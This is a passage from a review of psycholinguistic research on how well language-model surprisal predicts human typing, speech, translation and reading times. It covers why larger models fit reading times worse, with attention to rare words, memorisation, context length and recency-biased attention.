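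Chen and colleagues interpret the remaining effect as a sign that prediction is partly automatic and continues even when people have seen what comes next. Alternatively, an improbable word may take longer to type because it takes longer to read. Few people can memorise 50 words in 12 seconds, and the text stays on the screen during the race, so players presumably keep looking back at it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate typing delays from reading delays, and recommend laboratory experiments.

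Practice could produce the effect too. Anyone who types a lot has typed "of the" thousands of times and may type it quickly whether or not they expect "the". In *Typing as a window into chunking in language*, Blumenthal-Dramé and McConnell (2026) asked people to copy pairs of words that often occur together and pairs that don't. People started and typed the familiar pairs slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some people seemed to start the familiar pairs sooner, while others seemed to type them faster once they had started.

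That result is compatible with the TypeRacer study. If the second word of a familiar pair has 10 bits less surprisal than the second word of an unfamiliar one, the TypeRacer coefficient predicts that it will be typed only 20 milliseconds faster, and a word takes most of a second to type. An experiment of ordinary size could easily miss a difference that small, while 2.3 million typed words make even very small effects detectable.

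The timing of individual letters might help separate these explanations. In some theories of typing, a word's meaning and context can affect only the first keystroke, because the fingers then carry out a finished plan. In others, they continue to affect later keystrokes. The TypeRacer logs contain the time of every letter, but Chen and colleagues added up the times within each word, so their published analysis cannot distinguish between these theories.

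### Words that the speaker has yet to say

Copying differs from most language production because the copyist does not choose the words. The usual explanation of surprisal effects in reading is that each word forces the reader to update beliefs about the sentence. This does not carry over easily to speaking or writing freely, because a person doing either usually has some idea of what is coming, unlike a reader or listener.

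Speech offers better evidence on this point than typing does, and *What can typing tell us about language production?* argues that both depend on the same general production system. In *Back to the Future*, Upadhye and Futrell (2025) studied the durations of 435,795 words in recorded American telephone conversations. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on spontaneous conversation, rearranging some of the training sentences so that a single model could estimate a word's probability from the words before it, the words after it, or both.

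One of their measures isolates what the later words add:

gain from future context = log P(word | past and future words) − log P(word | past words)

In "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail", many verbs could follow the opening words. The phrase "through the mail" makes "send" much more likely, so the gain is large. In "I went to the post office to send packages through the mail", the opening already makes "send" likely, so the same phrase adds little.

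Words that were more predictable from the future context had shorter durations, and this effect was stronger than the effect of past context. A simpler measure, which compares a word's probability given only the later words with its probability given only the earlier ones, fitted the durations even better. Speakers may hurry through a word when they have the next words ready, or stretch it when they need time to find them, but we can't tell which from durations alone.

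Upadhye and Futrell also examined 773 cases in which speakers said a wrong word and corrected it. One speaker said "if people start becoming having chronic illness", where "becoming" fits the words before it but not those after it. Speakers were more likely to say a word by mistake if it was probable given the words before it, and less likely if it fitted the words after it, even after controlling for frequency and for similarity to the intended word in sound and meaning. The words already spoken seem to make some continuations easily available, even when others fit the speaker's plan better.

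In the TypeRacer data, left context had the stronger effect, which Chen and colleagues note is the reverse of earlier findings on speech. A difference between typing and speaking may explain the reversal, but the task may matter more. Copy typists take in a text from left to right and don't have to decide what to say, so their delays could resemble a reader's more than a speaker's. Comparing copying with free composition by the same typists would help to separate the two explanations.

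### Translators

Translators both read and write, and researchers can record the two activities separately. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Human Translation Difficulty with Neural Machine Translation*, studied 312 translators in 13 language pairs. Eye-trackers recorded how long the translators looked at each part of the original text and of their translation, and keystroke logs recorded how long they took to type the translation.

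Lim and colleagues compared two kinds of surprisal. Monolingual surprisal, from the multilingual model mGPT, depends only on the preceding words in the same language. Translation surprisal, from a translation model with 600 million parameters, also depends on the original sentence:

translation surprisal(word) = −log P(word | original sentence, translation so far)

Suppose a translator has typed "The minister signed the" and the next word in the Portuguese original is "tratado". A language model given only the English words must divide its probability among "letter", "order", "bill" and many others. A translation model can give most of it to "treaty", the word the translator probably has in mind.

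Lim and colleagues measured ΔLL over a baseline of length, frequency and position in the sentence.

| Measure | Monolingual surprisal | Translation surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time on the original | Improved predictions | Not applicable |
| Reading time on the translation | No significant improvement | Improved predictions |
| Typing duration | Improved predictions | Improved predictions, more than any other single predictor |

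Translation surprisal does not apply to the original sentence because the translation model processes all of it before predicting anything. The results for the translation support the idea that surprisal works best when the model has the same information as the person. A translator checking a sentence already knows what it should say, so the sentence's probability as standalone English is a poor guide to what the translator expects.

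Surprisal and translation time also clearly diverged for conjunctions and punctuation marks. In a subset of the data with shared English texts, these were among the fastest items to translate, yet both models gave them high surprisals. Lim and colleagues suggest that conjunctions such as "but" and "and" can be ambiguous between languages, and that punctuation conventions vary. Part of the mismatch may also arise because a comma takes one keystroke however improbable it is, and this comparison used average durations without adjusting for length.

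### No comparison across model sizes

Researchers have not yet tested whether the decline in fit also occurs in typing. Chen and colleagues used small recurrent networks, and Lim and colleagues used one language model and one translation model, so neither study shows whether a larger model of the same kind would predict typing times better or worse.

The closest comparison is an earlier conference abstract by Chen, Levy and Eisape, *The Effect of Context on Typing Time* (2021), which covers 100 TypeRacer users and 317,000 typed words. Bigram surprisal, which depends on only one neighbouring word, had a stronger effect on typing time than full-context surprisal. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reading, where models whose surprisals were closer to n-gram surprisals tended to match eye-tracking times better. However, Upadhye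 and Futrell found no such advantage for bigrams in spoken word durations.

The abstract also disagrees with the later TypeRacer paper about word frequency. In the abstract, frequency had no effect once the regression included the surprisals, whereas in the paper it had a much larger effect than context. The paper took its frequencies from a different source and left out bigram surprisal, which overlaps with frequency, so its frequency term may account for some of what bigram surprisal explained in the abstract.

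Limiting a model to one word of context differs from making it smaller, and the bigram result could reflect well-practised finger movements as easily as a typist's expectations. A direct test of model size would be fairly simple because Chen and colleagues have published their data. Researchers could compute surprisals with models that differ only in size and compare the gain in log-likelihood from each. They would also need typing data from people who were not copying to tell whether any decline in that gain came from reading or from production.

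## The decline in fit as models grow, and the words behind it

Until about 2020, most evidence suggested that the better a language model predicts text, the better its surprisals predict reading times. That made sense as long as people predicted text better than models did.

*Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function* (Goodkind and Bicknell, 2018) compared seven models trained on the same 800 million words of news. Four were n-gram models, one was a small recurrent network, and two blended the network's probabilities with those of the 5-gram model. The reading data were 289,726 gaze durations from the Dundee corpus.

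| Model | Perplexity | Total gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 291 | 151 |
| Trigram | 191 | 218 |
| 4-gram | 172 | 224 |
| 5-gram | 169 | 228 |
| Recurrent network | 113 | 231 |
| Blend, equal weights | 76 | 280 |
| Blend, best weights | 73 | 284 |

Perplexity accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the gain. The recurrent network was the exception. Its perplexity was a third lower than the 5-gram model's, but its surprisals predicted gaze durations hardly any better. The estimated slowdown per unit of surprisal was the same for the worst model as for the best, which supports older studies that relied on n-grams.

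Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, also found that lower perplexity generally meant a better fit, using the Dundee, Brown and Natural Stories corpora. They tested more than two dozen models, including transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, and trained each on at most 42 million tokens. N-gram models were again an exception, as 5-gram models fit Brown and Dundee about as well as neural models with far lower perplexities. Wilcox and colleagues also scored each model's knowledge of grammar on 34 tests, such as whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Once they had controlled for perplexity, these scores had no detectable relationship with fit.

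### The reversal

The first counterexample came from Japanese in 2021, as Kuribayashi and colleagues recount. The Japanese reading times covered phrase-sized units instead of words, which could have explained the result, but Oh, Clark and Schuler found the same pattern in English a year later. In a follow-up analysis for a paper on another question, they compared the four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the largest fitted reading times worst.

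In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) then tested the pattern with 17 models from three families. Models within a family have nearly the same design and training text, and differ mainly in their number of parameters, the values a network learns in training.

| Family | Models | Smallest (parameters) | Largest (parameters) | Training text (tokens, approximate) |
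|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 124 million | 1.6 billion | 15 billion |
| GPT-Neo | 5 | 125 million | 20 billion | 247 billion |
| OPT | 8 | 125 million | 66 billion | 180 billion |

The reading data were self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and go-past durations from Dundee. The baseline regression included word length and position. For the eye-tracking data, it also included the length of the eye movement and whether the reader had fixated the previous word. The baseline had no term for word frequency, but it allowed a separate adjustment for each distinct word.

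In all three families and on both corpora, the smallest model's surprisals improved the regression most, and the improvement shrank with each increase in model size. Within each family, ΔLL fell roughly linearly as log perplexity fell. The slope was statistically significant in five of the six family-corpus combinations and narrowly missed significance in the sixth, GPT-2 on Natural Stories.

Perplexity did not fully explain how well models predicted reading times. The two smallest OPT models had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of the same size, but they also predicted reading times better. The amount of training text does not seem to explain this, since the GPT-Neo models were trained on even more and did no better than OPT.

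*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) extended the test to 26 models, including GPT-3, Falcon and LLaMA-2 with up to 70 billion parameters. On Natural Stories, the gain from the current word's surprisal was 15.6 with the smallest GPT-2 and 4.5 with the largest LLaMA-2, on the study's own scale. On Dundee it fell from 15.2 to 8.2. The gain was significant for every model, so surprisal from the largest models still helps to predict reading times, but only about a third to a half as much as surprisal from the smallest GPT-2.

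The decline was also less regular in this study. On Dundee, the fit of the OPT models fell to 9.1 at 13 billion parameters, then partly recovered to 10.3 at 66 billion. Differences in method could be responsible. Kuribayashi and colleagues gave the models only the current sentence as context and averaged gaze durations over readers, whereas Oh and Schuler gave them as much of the text as would fit and kept each reader's go-past durations separate.

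### Names, nouns and function words

A worse overall fit could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from large errors on a few kinds of words. To find out which, Oh and Schuler examined the difference between the predicted and actual reading time for every word. Using hand-annotated grammatical analyses of both corpora, they grouped words by part of speech, by whether they belonged to a name, and by their role in the sentence structure. For each group, they measured how steeply the errors grew as perplexity fell. They then set aside the group with the steepest rise and repeated the search on the remaining words.

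Names ranked in the top two groups for every model family on both corpora, followed by other nouns and adjectives. The regressions underestimated reading times for these words, by more as model size increased. The largest model in a family typically gave these words an average surprisal more than 2 bits lower than the smallest model did, so it gave them over four times the probability.

Names show the mismatch most clearly. After "Elvis", a large model can give "Presley" a probability close to 1, so the surname has almost no surprisal, but people don't speed up accordingly. Oh and Schuler cite experiments in which people took longer to process names than ordinary nouns such as "singer", perhaps because a name brings many associations to mind.

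For some function words, the regressions based on larger models instead predicted reading times that were too long. This happened with modal verbs such as "could" and "should" in Natural Stories, and with conjunctions in Dundee. The average surprisal of modals differed by less than 1 bit between the smallest and largest models. The errors came from the regression, which has to use the same number of milliseconds per bit for all words.

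An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that readers need an extra 40 milliseconds for a surname and 20 for a modal, and that the regression makes extra time strictly proportional to surprisal. A small model assigns 10 bits to the surname and 5 to the modal, so a slope of 4 milliseconds per bit predicts both times exactly. A larger model assigns only 7 bits to the surname and the same 5 to the modal, so no slope can fit both. With equal numbers of each, the best compromise is about 5.1 milliseconds per bit, which predicts 36 milliseconds for the surname and 26 for the modal. The surname's predicted time is now too short and the modal's too long, even though the two models differ only in the surprisal they assign to surnames.

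The Dundee data also suggested that the problem lies with particular words. Regressions that used a larger model's surprisals initially had errors of about the same size as the others, but they needed larger adjustments for individual words, which the log-likelihood penalises. The errors showed the same trend as ΔLL only after Oh and Schuler removed these adjustments.

Grammatical structure mattered less. The search found some words that complete a long-distance dependency, such as a verb far from its subject, and some at the ends of deeply embedded phrases. But most of these words were nouns, adjectives or verbs, so it is unclear whether the structure or the type of word caused the errors.

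### A rise followed by a fall

The older and newer findings come from very different models, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. Fit improved among models trained on less than about a billion tokens and declined among models trained on at least 15 billion. The newer models also had far more parameters, so the comparison could not show which difference mattered.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, separated the effects of model size and amount of training data using Pythia, a family of models built for research on training. They used eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. The developers had saved copies of each model at many points during training, so Oh and Schuler could compute surprisals from the same model after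 it had seen different amounts of text.

On both Natural Stories and Dundee, most of the models fit reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens (each step covers 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens). At that point, larger models did not fit systematically better or worse than smaller ones. A consistent difference appeared only with further training, and by the end each larger model fit worse than the next smaller one.

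A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than ten years to read two billion tokens. The peak therefore doesn't correspond to a realistic amount of human reading, and its location is better evidence about how transformers learn than about how people do.

Oh and Schuler also trained eight smaller models on the first 10,000 steps of the same training data. The largest was the same size as the smallest Pythia model. At the end of training, a model with only two layers fitted reading times best. The models that predicted text better fitted worse, and so did the models smaller than the two-layer one. The smallest models presumably could not learn enough to resemble a reader.

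Oh and Schuler plotted fit to reading times against perplexity and found that models of different sizes fell on one continuous curve. As perplexity decreased, fit first improved and then worsened. This suggests that size matters mainly because larger models can reach lower perplexity. A large model early in training and a smaller one later on can have the same perplexity and fit reading times about equally well.

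This reconciles the two sets of findings, because Goodkind and Bicknell's models and those of Wilcox and colleagues were on the rising part of the curve, while fully trained GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models are on the falling part. But when Oh and Schuler ran the small models from the 2020 study through their own regressions, those models generally fitted reading times worse than the large pre-trained ones did, so the decline has not undone the earlier improvement.

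The regressions in the Pythia study left out word frequency, and Oh and Schuler acknowledge that including it might move the peak in fit away from two billion tokens. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) goes further and treats that figure as a coincidence. On its account, fit peaks when certain attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text, rapidly become specialised. The timing of the two events was strongly correlated, but disabling individual heads gave mixed results.

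### Rare words

Among the word groups behind the decline, names, nouns and adjectives are often rare, while function words are common. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) asked whether word frequency alone could account for the decline. They used 25 models, adding the Pythia family to the three earlier families, and the Natural Stories, Dundee, GECO and Provo corpora.

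This time the regressions included word frequency, based on counts from about 33 billion tokens. They also predicted the logarithm of reading time, which amounts to assuming that effort rises faster than surprisal, the shape that tends to suit larger models. Smaller models still had smaller errors overall on all four corpora. The decline therefore does not depend on omitting word frequency or on assuming a linear relationship between effort and surprisal.

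Oh and colleagues then divided the words of each corpus into fifths, from the rarest to the most common. In every corpus, the errors were largest among the rarest fifth and grew most steeply there as perplexity fell. To check that this was not due to a chance grouping, they randomly reassigned words to the fifths many times and found that the slope for the rarest fifth was significantly steeper than for the others.

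The reason was again that models of different sizes gave common words similar surprisals, but larger models gave rare words much lower ones. The regressions therefore underestimated reading times for rare words and compensated by overestimating those for common words.

The saved copies of Pythia showed when this difference arises. For roughly the first 256 training steps, all the models mainly learned to predict common tokens. They then improved on rarer ones, and until step 1,000 this made their surprisals better predictors of reading times, mostly because the errors in predicting reading times for rare words shrank. From step 2,000 on, the larger models became better than the smaller ones at predicting rare words, and the reading-time errors started to grow again, fastest for the largest models. The same process explains why more parameters and more training text both eventually worsen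 the fit.

Frequency is a simpler explanation than a list of word classes, but the two overlap heavily. A surname may worsen the fit because it is rare or because the first name makes it so predictable. Neither study compares names with ordinary nouns of the same frequency, which would help separate these explanations.

The finding also bears on Shain's result that word frequency predicts reading times even after accounting for surprisal. Readers may have a separate difficulty with rare words, or large models may have been trained on so many examples of these words that their surprisals no longer reflect how unexpected a reader finds them. Oh and colleagues consider both explanations possible. Only the second would make the decline evidence that a model's predictions have moved away from a reader's expectations.

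Larger models predict rare words so well because of memory, knowledge and local word sequences, and researchers have tested each factor separately.

### Test texts in the training data

Like GPT-3, the other models may have been trained on the experimental texts. Most of these texts are available online, and larger models can memorise more of their training data, so the decline in fit could be an artefact of memorisation.

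In *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages*, Wilcox, Meister and colleagues (2023) raised this worry and tested it on small models by adding half or all of the experimental texts to the training data. The fit was slightly worse with the texts added (a ΔLL of about 0.017 instead of 0.018), but the difference was not significant. Small models memorise less than large ones, so the result may not hold for large models.

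Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched the training text of Pythia and a public reconstruction of GPT-2's for passages from five English reading corpora. Apart from some short passages in the Provo corpus, no text appeared in full in both collections. Most of the Provo passages with a large overlap occurred fewer than ten times among billions of tokens.

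Oh and colleagues also trained three new models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on 21 billion tokens of text that never shared more than 11 consecutive tokens with any of the experimental texts. The larger models still fitted reading times worse on all five corpora. When they then trained the models on the experimental texts, the fit of the larger models worsened most. The decline therefore occurs without leakage, though severe leakage would exaggerate it.

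The experiment shows that the decline begins at model sizes and amounts of training where memorised test texts cannot explain it. The 162-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards, however, so the experiment doesn't measure how much leakage affects models hundreds of times larger.

### Other languages

Nearly all of this evidence concerns English, and the largest study of other languages seems to contradict it. Wilcox and colleagues trained 104 models in 13 languages, on between a million and more than a billion tokens of text, and compared them on gaze durations from the MECO corpus. Better models fitted reading times better in every language except Finnish and German.

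These models were all fairly small, with six layers, and Wilcox and colleagues note that even the best of them predicted text far worse than the models that had shown the decline. The results therefore extend the rising part of the curve to more languages but leave open whether a fall follows.

To test whether fit declines as models grow, researchers need families of models that differ only in size and training, and few exist outside English. A Dutch study by Boeve and Bogaerts, for example, had to compare models with different designs and training texts. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that De Varda and Marelli used existing multilingual models and found that larger ones predicted early eye-tracking measures worse but late measures better.

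To fill the gap for Mandarin Chinese, Zhu and colleagues trained a family of five models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. They saved 40 copies of each model during training and tested them on three eye-tracking corpora: GECO-CN (a detective novel), HKP (news reports) and MECO (encyclopedia-style articles). The table shows the average gain in log-likelihood late in training. The gains are totals, so they are comparable within a row but not between corpora. Total reading time is the combined duration of all fixations on a word, including later returns to it.

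| Corpus | Measure | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | Gaze duration | 990 | 1,086 | 1,206 | 1,249 | 1,322 |
| GECO-CN | Total reading time | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP | Gaze duration | 221 | 237 | 227 | 179 | 170 |
| HKP | Total reading time | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO | Gaze duration | 99 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 28 |
| MECO | Total reading time | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

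Fit declined sharply with model size on the encyclopedia articles, where the largest model's surprisals improved predictions of reading effort by little more than a quarter as much as the smallest model's. Medium-sized models fit best on the news reports, and on the novel the fit kept improving with size.

The point of best fit also varied with the text. For the news reports, the largest model fit total reading times best after about 2.5 billion training tokens, close to the English figure. For the encyclopedia articles, the fit was best after 170 million tokens, and for the novel after 13.5 billion, with almost no decline afterwards.

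Zhu and colleagues suspect that genre may play a part but couldn't test this because they had only one narrative text. English data suggest that genre isn't the whole explanation. Readers in the English GECO corpus read the same novel as those in GECO-CN, Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, and the decline does occur in the English data. It occurred even with the leakage-free English models, which were in the same size range as the smaller Chinese models and were trained on a similar amount of text.

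The Chinese readers, the translation or the measurements must therefore matter too. Chinese has no spaces between words, and the word boundaries in the reading data often disagree with the models' tokens. Where this happened, Zhu and colleagues had to merge words into longer units and drop the merged words' gaze durations. This affected 22 percent of the units in GECO-CN, compared with 14 and 10 percent in the other two corpora. Whatever the cause, the same model can be on the rising part of the curve for one text and the falling part for another, so a single corpus can't establish the decline for a language.

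### Instruction-tuned models

The models considered so far are base models, trained only to predict text. The assistants that most people use have also gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, using examples of good answers or people's ratings of the model's own answers. Since this training is meant to make models do what people want, one might hope that it also brings their predictions closer to readers' expectations.

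Kuribayashi and colleagues compared seven tuned models with base models from the same families. The gains from surprisal below are on the same scale as before, where the smallest GPT-2 scored about 15 on both corpora.

| Base model → tuned model | Dundee, base | Dundee, tuned | Natural Stories, base | Natural Stories, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 10.3 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 9.4 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
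| LLaMA-2 70B | 8.2 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.1 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Falcon 40B | 8.5 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 9.9 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 9.9 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 5.8 |

Tuning improved the fit in eight of the 14 comparisons and worsened it in six. The fit improved for both Falcon models, worsened for both GPT-3.5 models, and improved in some LLaMA-2 comparisons but worsened in others. Kuribayashi and colleagues also tested two measures of a model's uncertainty before the next word. The tuned LLaMA-2 models mostly did worse than the base models on these measures.

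The gains are smaller than the tuned models' perplexity would predict. Tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. For example, the perplexity of the smallest LLaMA-2 on Dundee doubled from 76 to 153. Among base models, higher perplexity goes with a better fit to reading times, but the tuned models fitted worse than this trend would predict in 32 of 34 comparisons across all the measures.

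One explanation from Kuribayashi and colleagues is that tuning distorts the statistics a model has learned from natural text. Another is that it rewards correct answers to a far wider range of questions than any one person could answer. Asking the tuned models to continue text using simple grammar helped, but small base models still did better. Asking a model how hard a word would be to read worked less well than using its probabilities.

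The result bears on the argument about values because it separates two senses of "aligned with people". A model can learn to give answers that people prefer without its word predictions coming to match what readers expect. Fit to reading times therefore isn't a simple measure of how well training on human preferences has worked, though a poor fit doesn't make a model worse at learning what people value.

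### The models tested so far

Most tests of the decline use models that are several years old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, GPT-Neo and OPT from 2021 and 2022, and Pythia, LLaMA-2 and Falcon from 2023. Even *The Depth of a Prediction* (November 2026), which covers six eye-tracking corpora, relies on GPT-2, OPT and Pythia. These models suit such tests because they come in many sizes and anyone can download them. Pythia's training text and the copies saved during its training are also public.

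*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) uses somewhat newer models, including Mistral 7B and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 2024. But it relates the average surprisal of a whole passage to how easily people read it, so it does not test whether larger models are worse at predicting the time people spend on each word.

The newest open-weight family in a word-by-word test seems to be Gemstone, from 2025. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* uses the 22 Gemstone models alongside Pythia and a replication of GPT-2. The largest Gemstone model has only 2 billion parameters, and its developers built the family to study the effects of a network's width and depth, not to compete with the best models. The Chinese models from 2026 are even smaller.

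Researchers do not appear to have tested the large open-weight models of 2025 and 2026. The leading commercial models are harder to test, because their developers do not have to reveal the probability of each word. Kuribayashi and colleagues could not obtain probabilities for the full vocabulary even from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Oh and Schuler predicted that models would keep getting worse at matching readers as they grew. Results up to 70 billion parameters mostly support this, but the partial recovery of the largest OPT models on Dundee and the steady improvement on the Chinese novel make it less certain that the trend will continue. The trend also depends on the measure of effort. Kuribayashi and colleagues point out that larger models often predict electrical brain responses better, although *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports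 a decline for brain scans.

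## Tests of the causes: memory, knowledge and local word statistics

Oh and Linzen attribute the decline in fit to two memory abilities that they call superhuman. A large language model retains far more of its training text than a person retains from a lifetime of reading, and it has access to every earlier word of the current text when it predicts the next one. Both abilities make some words much more probable for the model than for a reader.

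Oh and Linzen's example of long-term memory is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", followed by "Tupelo". The last word should be easy for readers who know where Presley was born, but many never learned it or have forgotten. A large model has almost certainly stored the fact. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models can also memorise some passages after seeing them only a few times. Oh and Linzen expect the same problem with set phrases, because a model has probably stored idioms from more dialects than any one speaker knows.

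A transformer's short-term memory comes from its design. To predict a word, it takes weighted averages of its internal states for the earlier words, a step called attention, and nothing in this step makes older words fade. Someone reading a long novel may forget a minor character's name, but a transformer can copy it from thousands of words earlier.

Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their account preliminary, because much of it comes from ordinary texts that nobody wrote to test memory.

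### Knowledge

The large errors on rare words fit this account, since factual knowledge helps most in predicting names and other rare words. A more direct test is to vary how much text about a subject a model is trained on and see whether it then matches readers who know that subject. Škrjanec and Demberg (2026) did this in *Language models that match reader experience are better predictors of reading times*. Oh and Linzen report that training on some specialised text, such as biology and physics textbooks, made models better at predicting how people with that expertise read, but training on too much made the predictions worse. One would expect this if a physics student knows more physics than the average reader but has not memorised the textbooks.

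Textbooks also have specialised vocabulary and a particular style, so the improvement may not come from facts. Oh and Linzen propose a cleaner experiment, in which people read sentences about real people and places and then say which facts they already knew. If the account is right, a model's surprisal for "Tupelo" should be too low for readers who did not know the birthplace and about right for those who did.

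Missing knowledge does not explain every case. Readers do not speed up on "Presley" after "Elvis" as much as large models predict, although most readers surely know the name.

Readers' expectations may also be less specific than a model's. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the exact next word, so a model that has stored the birthplace puts most of its probability on "Tupelo". A reader who does not know the birthplace still expects a city, which may make any plausible city somewhat easier to read. Researchers could try to edit the fact out of the model, but the model might still spread its probability over other cities differently than a reader would.

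### Shorter contexts

The simplest way to limit a model's short-term memory is to delete the earlier words. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, computed each word's surprisal from all the preceding words in the sentence, and then from only the last few. They compared the results with gaze durations from the English Dundee corpus and the Japanese BCCWJ-EyeTrack corpus. The table shows ΔLL in thousandths of a nat for some of their models.

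| Language and model | Parameters | Whole sentence so far | Four preceding words | Two preceding words | One preceding word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| English, GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| English, GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| English, GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
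| English, trained on Wikipedia | 29 million | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Japanese, trained on Wikipedia and news | 335 million | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Japanese, trained on Wikipedia and news | 29 million | 10.7 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 12.8 |

The largest GPT-2 fit the reading data clearly worse than the smallest when both had the whole sentence as context, but the two were almost level when they had only one preceding word. Shortening the context therefore removed most of the decline in fit with model size within this family. Larger English models gained more from the shorter context, and the smallest gained nothing. All the Japanese models improved, though a "word" in the Japanese data is a whole phrase, so one preceding word contains more information than in English.

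Kuribayashi and colleagues warn against concluding too quickly that readers forget almost everything. Shortening the context also makes a model less confident, and other ways of lowering its confidence, such as raising the temperature of its predictions, might have the same effect. One of their analyses also fits poorly with a simple memory account. The full sentence should help most with words that depend grammatically on something far back, such as a verb separated from its subject, but it gave no advantage on such words in English and helped only at moderate distances in Japanese.

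They also never gave the models more than the current sentence. Kajikawa and colleagues tested GPT-2 with 28 context lengths, from a single token to 1,023. On most measures, fit reached a small peak at two to four tokens, fell as the context grew to about 20, and then rose again. The best fit overall came with roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens. A very short context therefore does have an advantage, but only over somewhat longer ones, and an experiment limited to single sentences misses the later rise. The rise was less consistent in the Provo corpus, where the passages average only about 60 tokens.

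Longer contexts may help because they show which people and things a text is about. After "Mary pushed Sue. The poor girl", for example, a reader takes the girl to be Sue and uses that to predict how the sentence will continue. To test this, Kajikawa and colleagues replaced mentions of recurring people and things with pronouns, so that "the tall buffalo hunter" became "he". They changed only the preceding context and still computed surprisal for the original words. With the longest contexts, ΔLL fell by between 16.5 percent (first fixations in Provo) and 42.4 percent (gaze durations in OneStop, a large corpus of people reading news articles).

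Pronouns also make a text vaguer, which alone could have worsened the fit. As a control, Kajikawa and colleagues replaced a similar number of tokens, but only for people and things that appear once. This worsened the fit significantly less on the longer texts, while the two kinds of replacement did not differ in Provo. Readers therefore seem to use information from hundreds of words back, even if they have forgotten the wording, and a hard limit on context removes that information.

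Proper nouns were again an exception. A longer context lowered GPT-2's surprisal more for them than for any other type of word, but it did not make their reading times reliably easier to predict. This fits Oh and Linzen's suggestion that models are too good at recalling names from earlier in a text.

### Gradual forgetting

Human memory fades gradually, so a penalty on distant words may be more realistic than a cutoff. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, tested a method called ALiBi, which other researchers had developed to help transformers with long inputs. Attention assigns each earlier token a score for how well it matches what the model is looking for, and ALiBi subtracts an amount that grows with distance:

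new score = original score − m × distance in tokens

The model then exponentiates the scores to obtain the weights, so the penalty multiplies a token's weight by e^(−m × distance) before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Each layer had four attention heads, which compute separate weights, with *m* set to 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256. For a token 20 positions back, the multipliers are 0.007, 0.29, 0.73 and 0.92, so the first head can use hardly anything beyond the last few words, while the penalty has very little effect on the fourth.

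Clark and colleagues found that adding the penalty to an already trained model worsened its overall fit to six English corpora. Training a model with the penalty from the start gave a total log-likelihood more than 400 higher than an ordinary transformer's. This gain was statistically significant but small, at about 0.0005 nats for each of roughly 732,000 reading times. Using different slopes for different heads seems to matter, perhaps because heads with different ranges can track different grammatical relations.

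Bu and colleagues could not confirm this improvement in a broader comparison. They trained models with two or four layers on 10 million, 100 million or 2 billion tokens, which gave six settings, and tested several kinds of forgetting in each:

- ALiBi, as before.
- A fixed window of two, three or five tokens at each layer.
- The Forgetting Transformer, which learns how much each word should weaken access to everything before it.
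- Stick-breaking attention, in which a word that receives a lot of attention leaves less for the words before it.

None of them fit reading times significantly better than an ordinary transformer in any setting. ALiBi was slightly better in two of the four-layer settings and worse in all the two-layer ones. Clark and colleagues used a two-layer model and about 2 billion tokens from the same text collection, but even the setting closest to theirs did not reproduce their gain. The fixed windows were significantly worse than the ordinary transformer in every setting.

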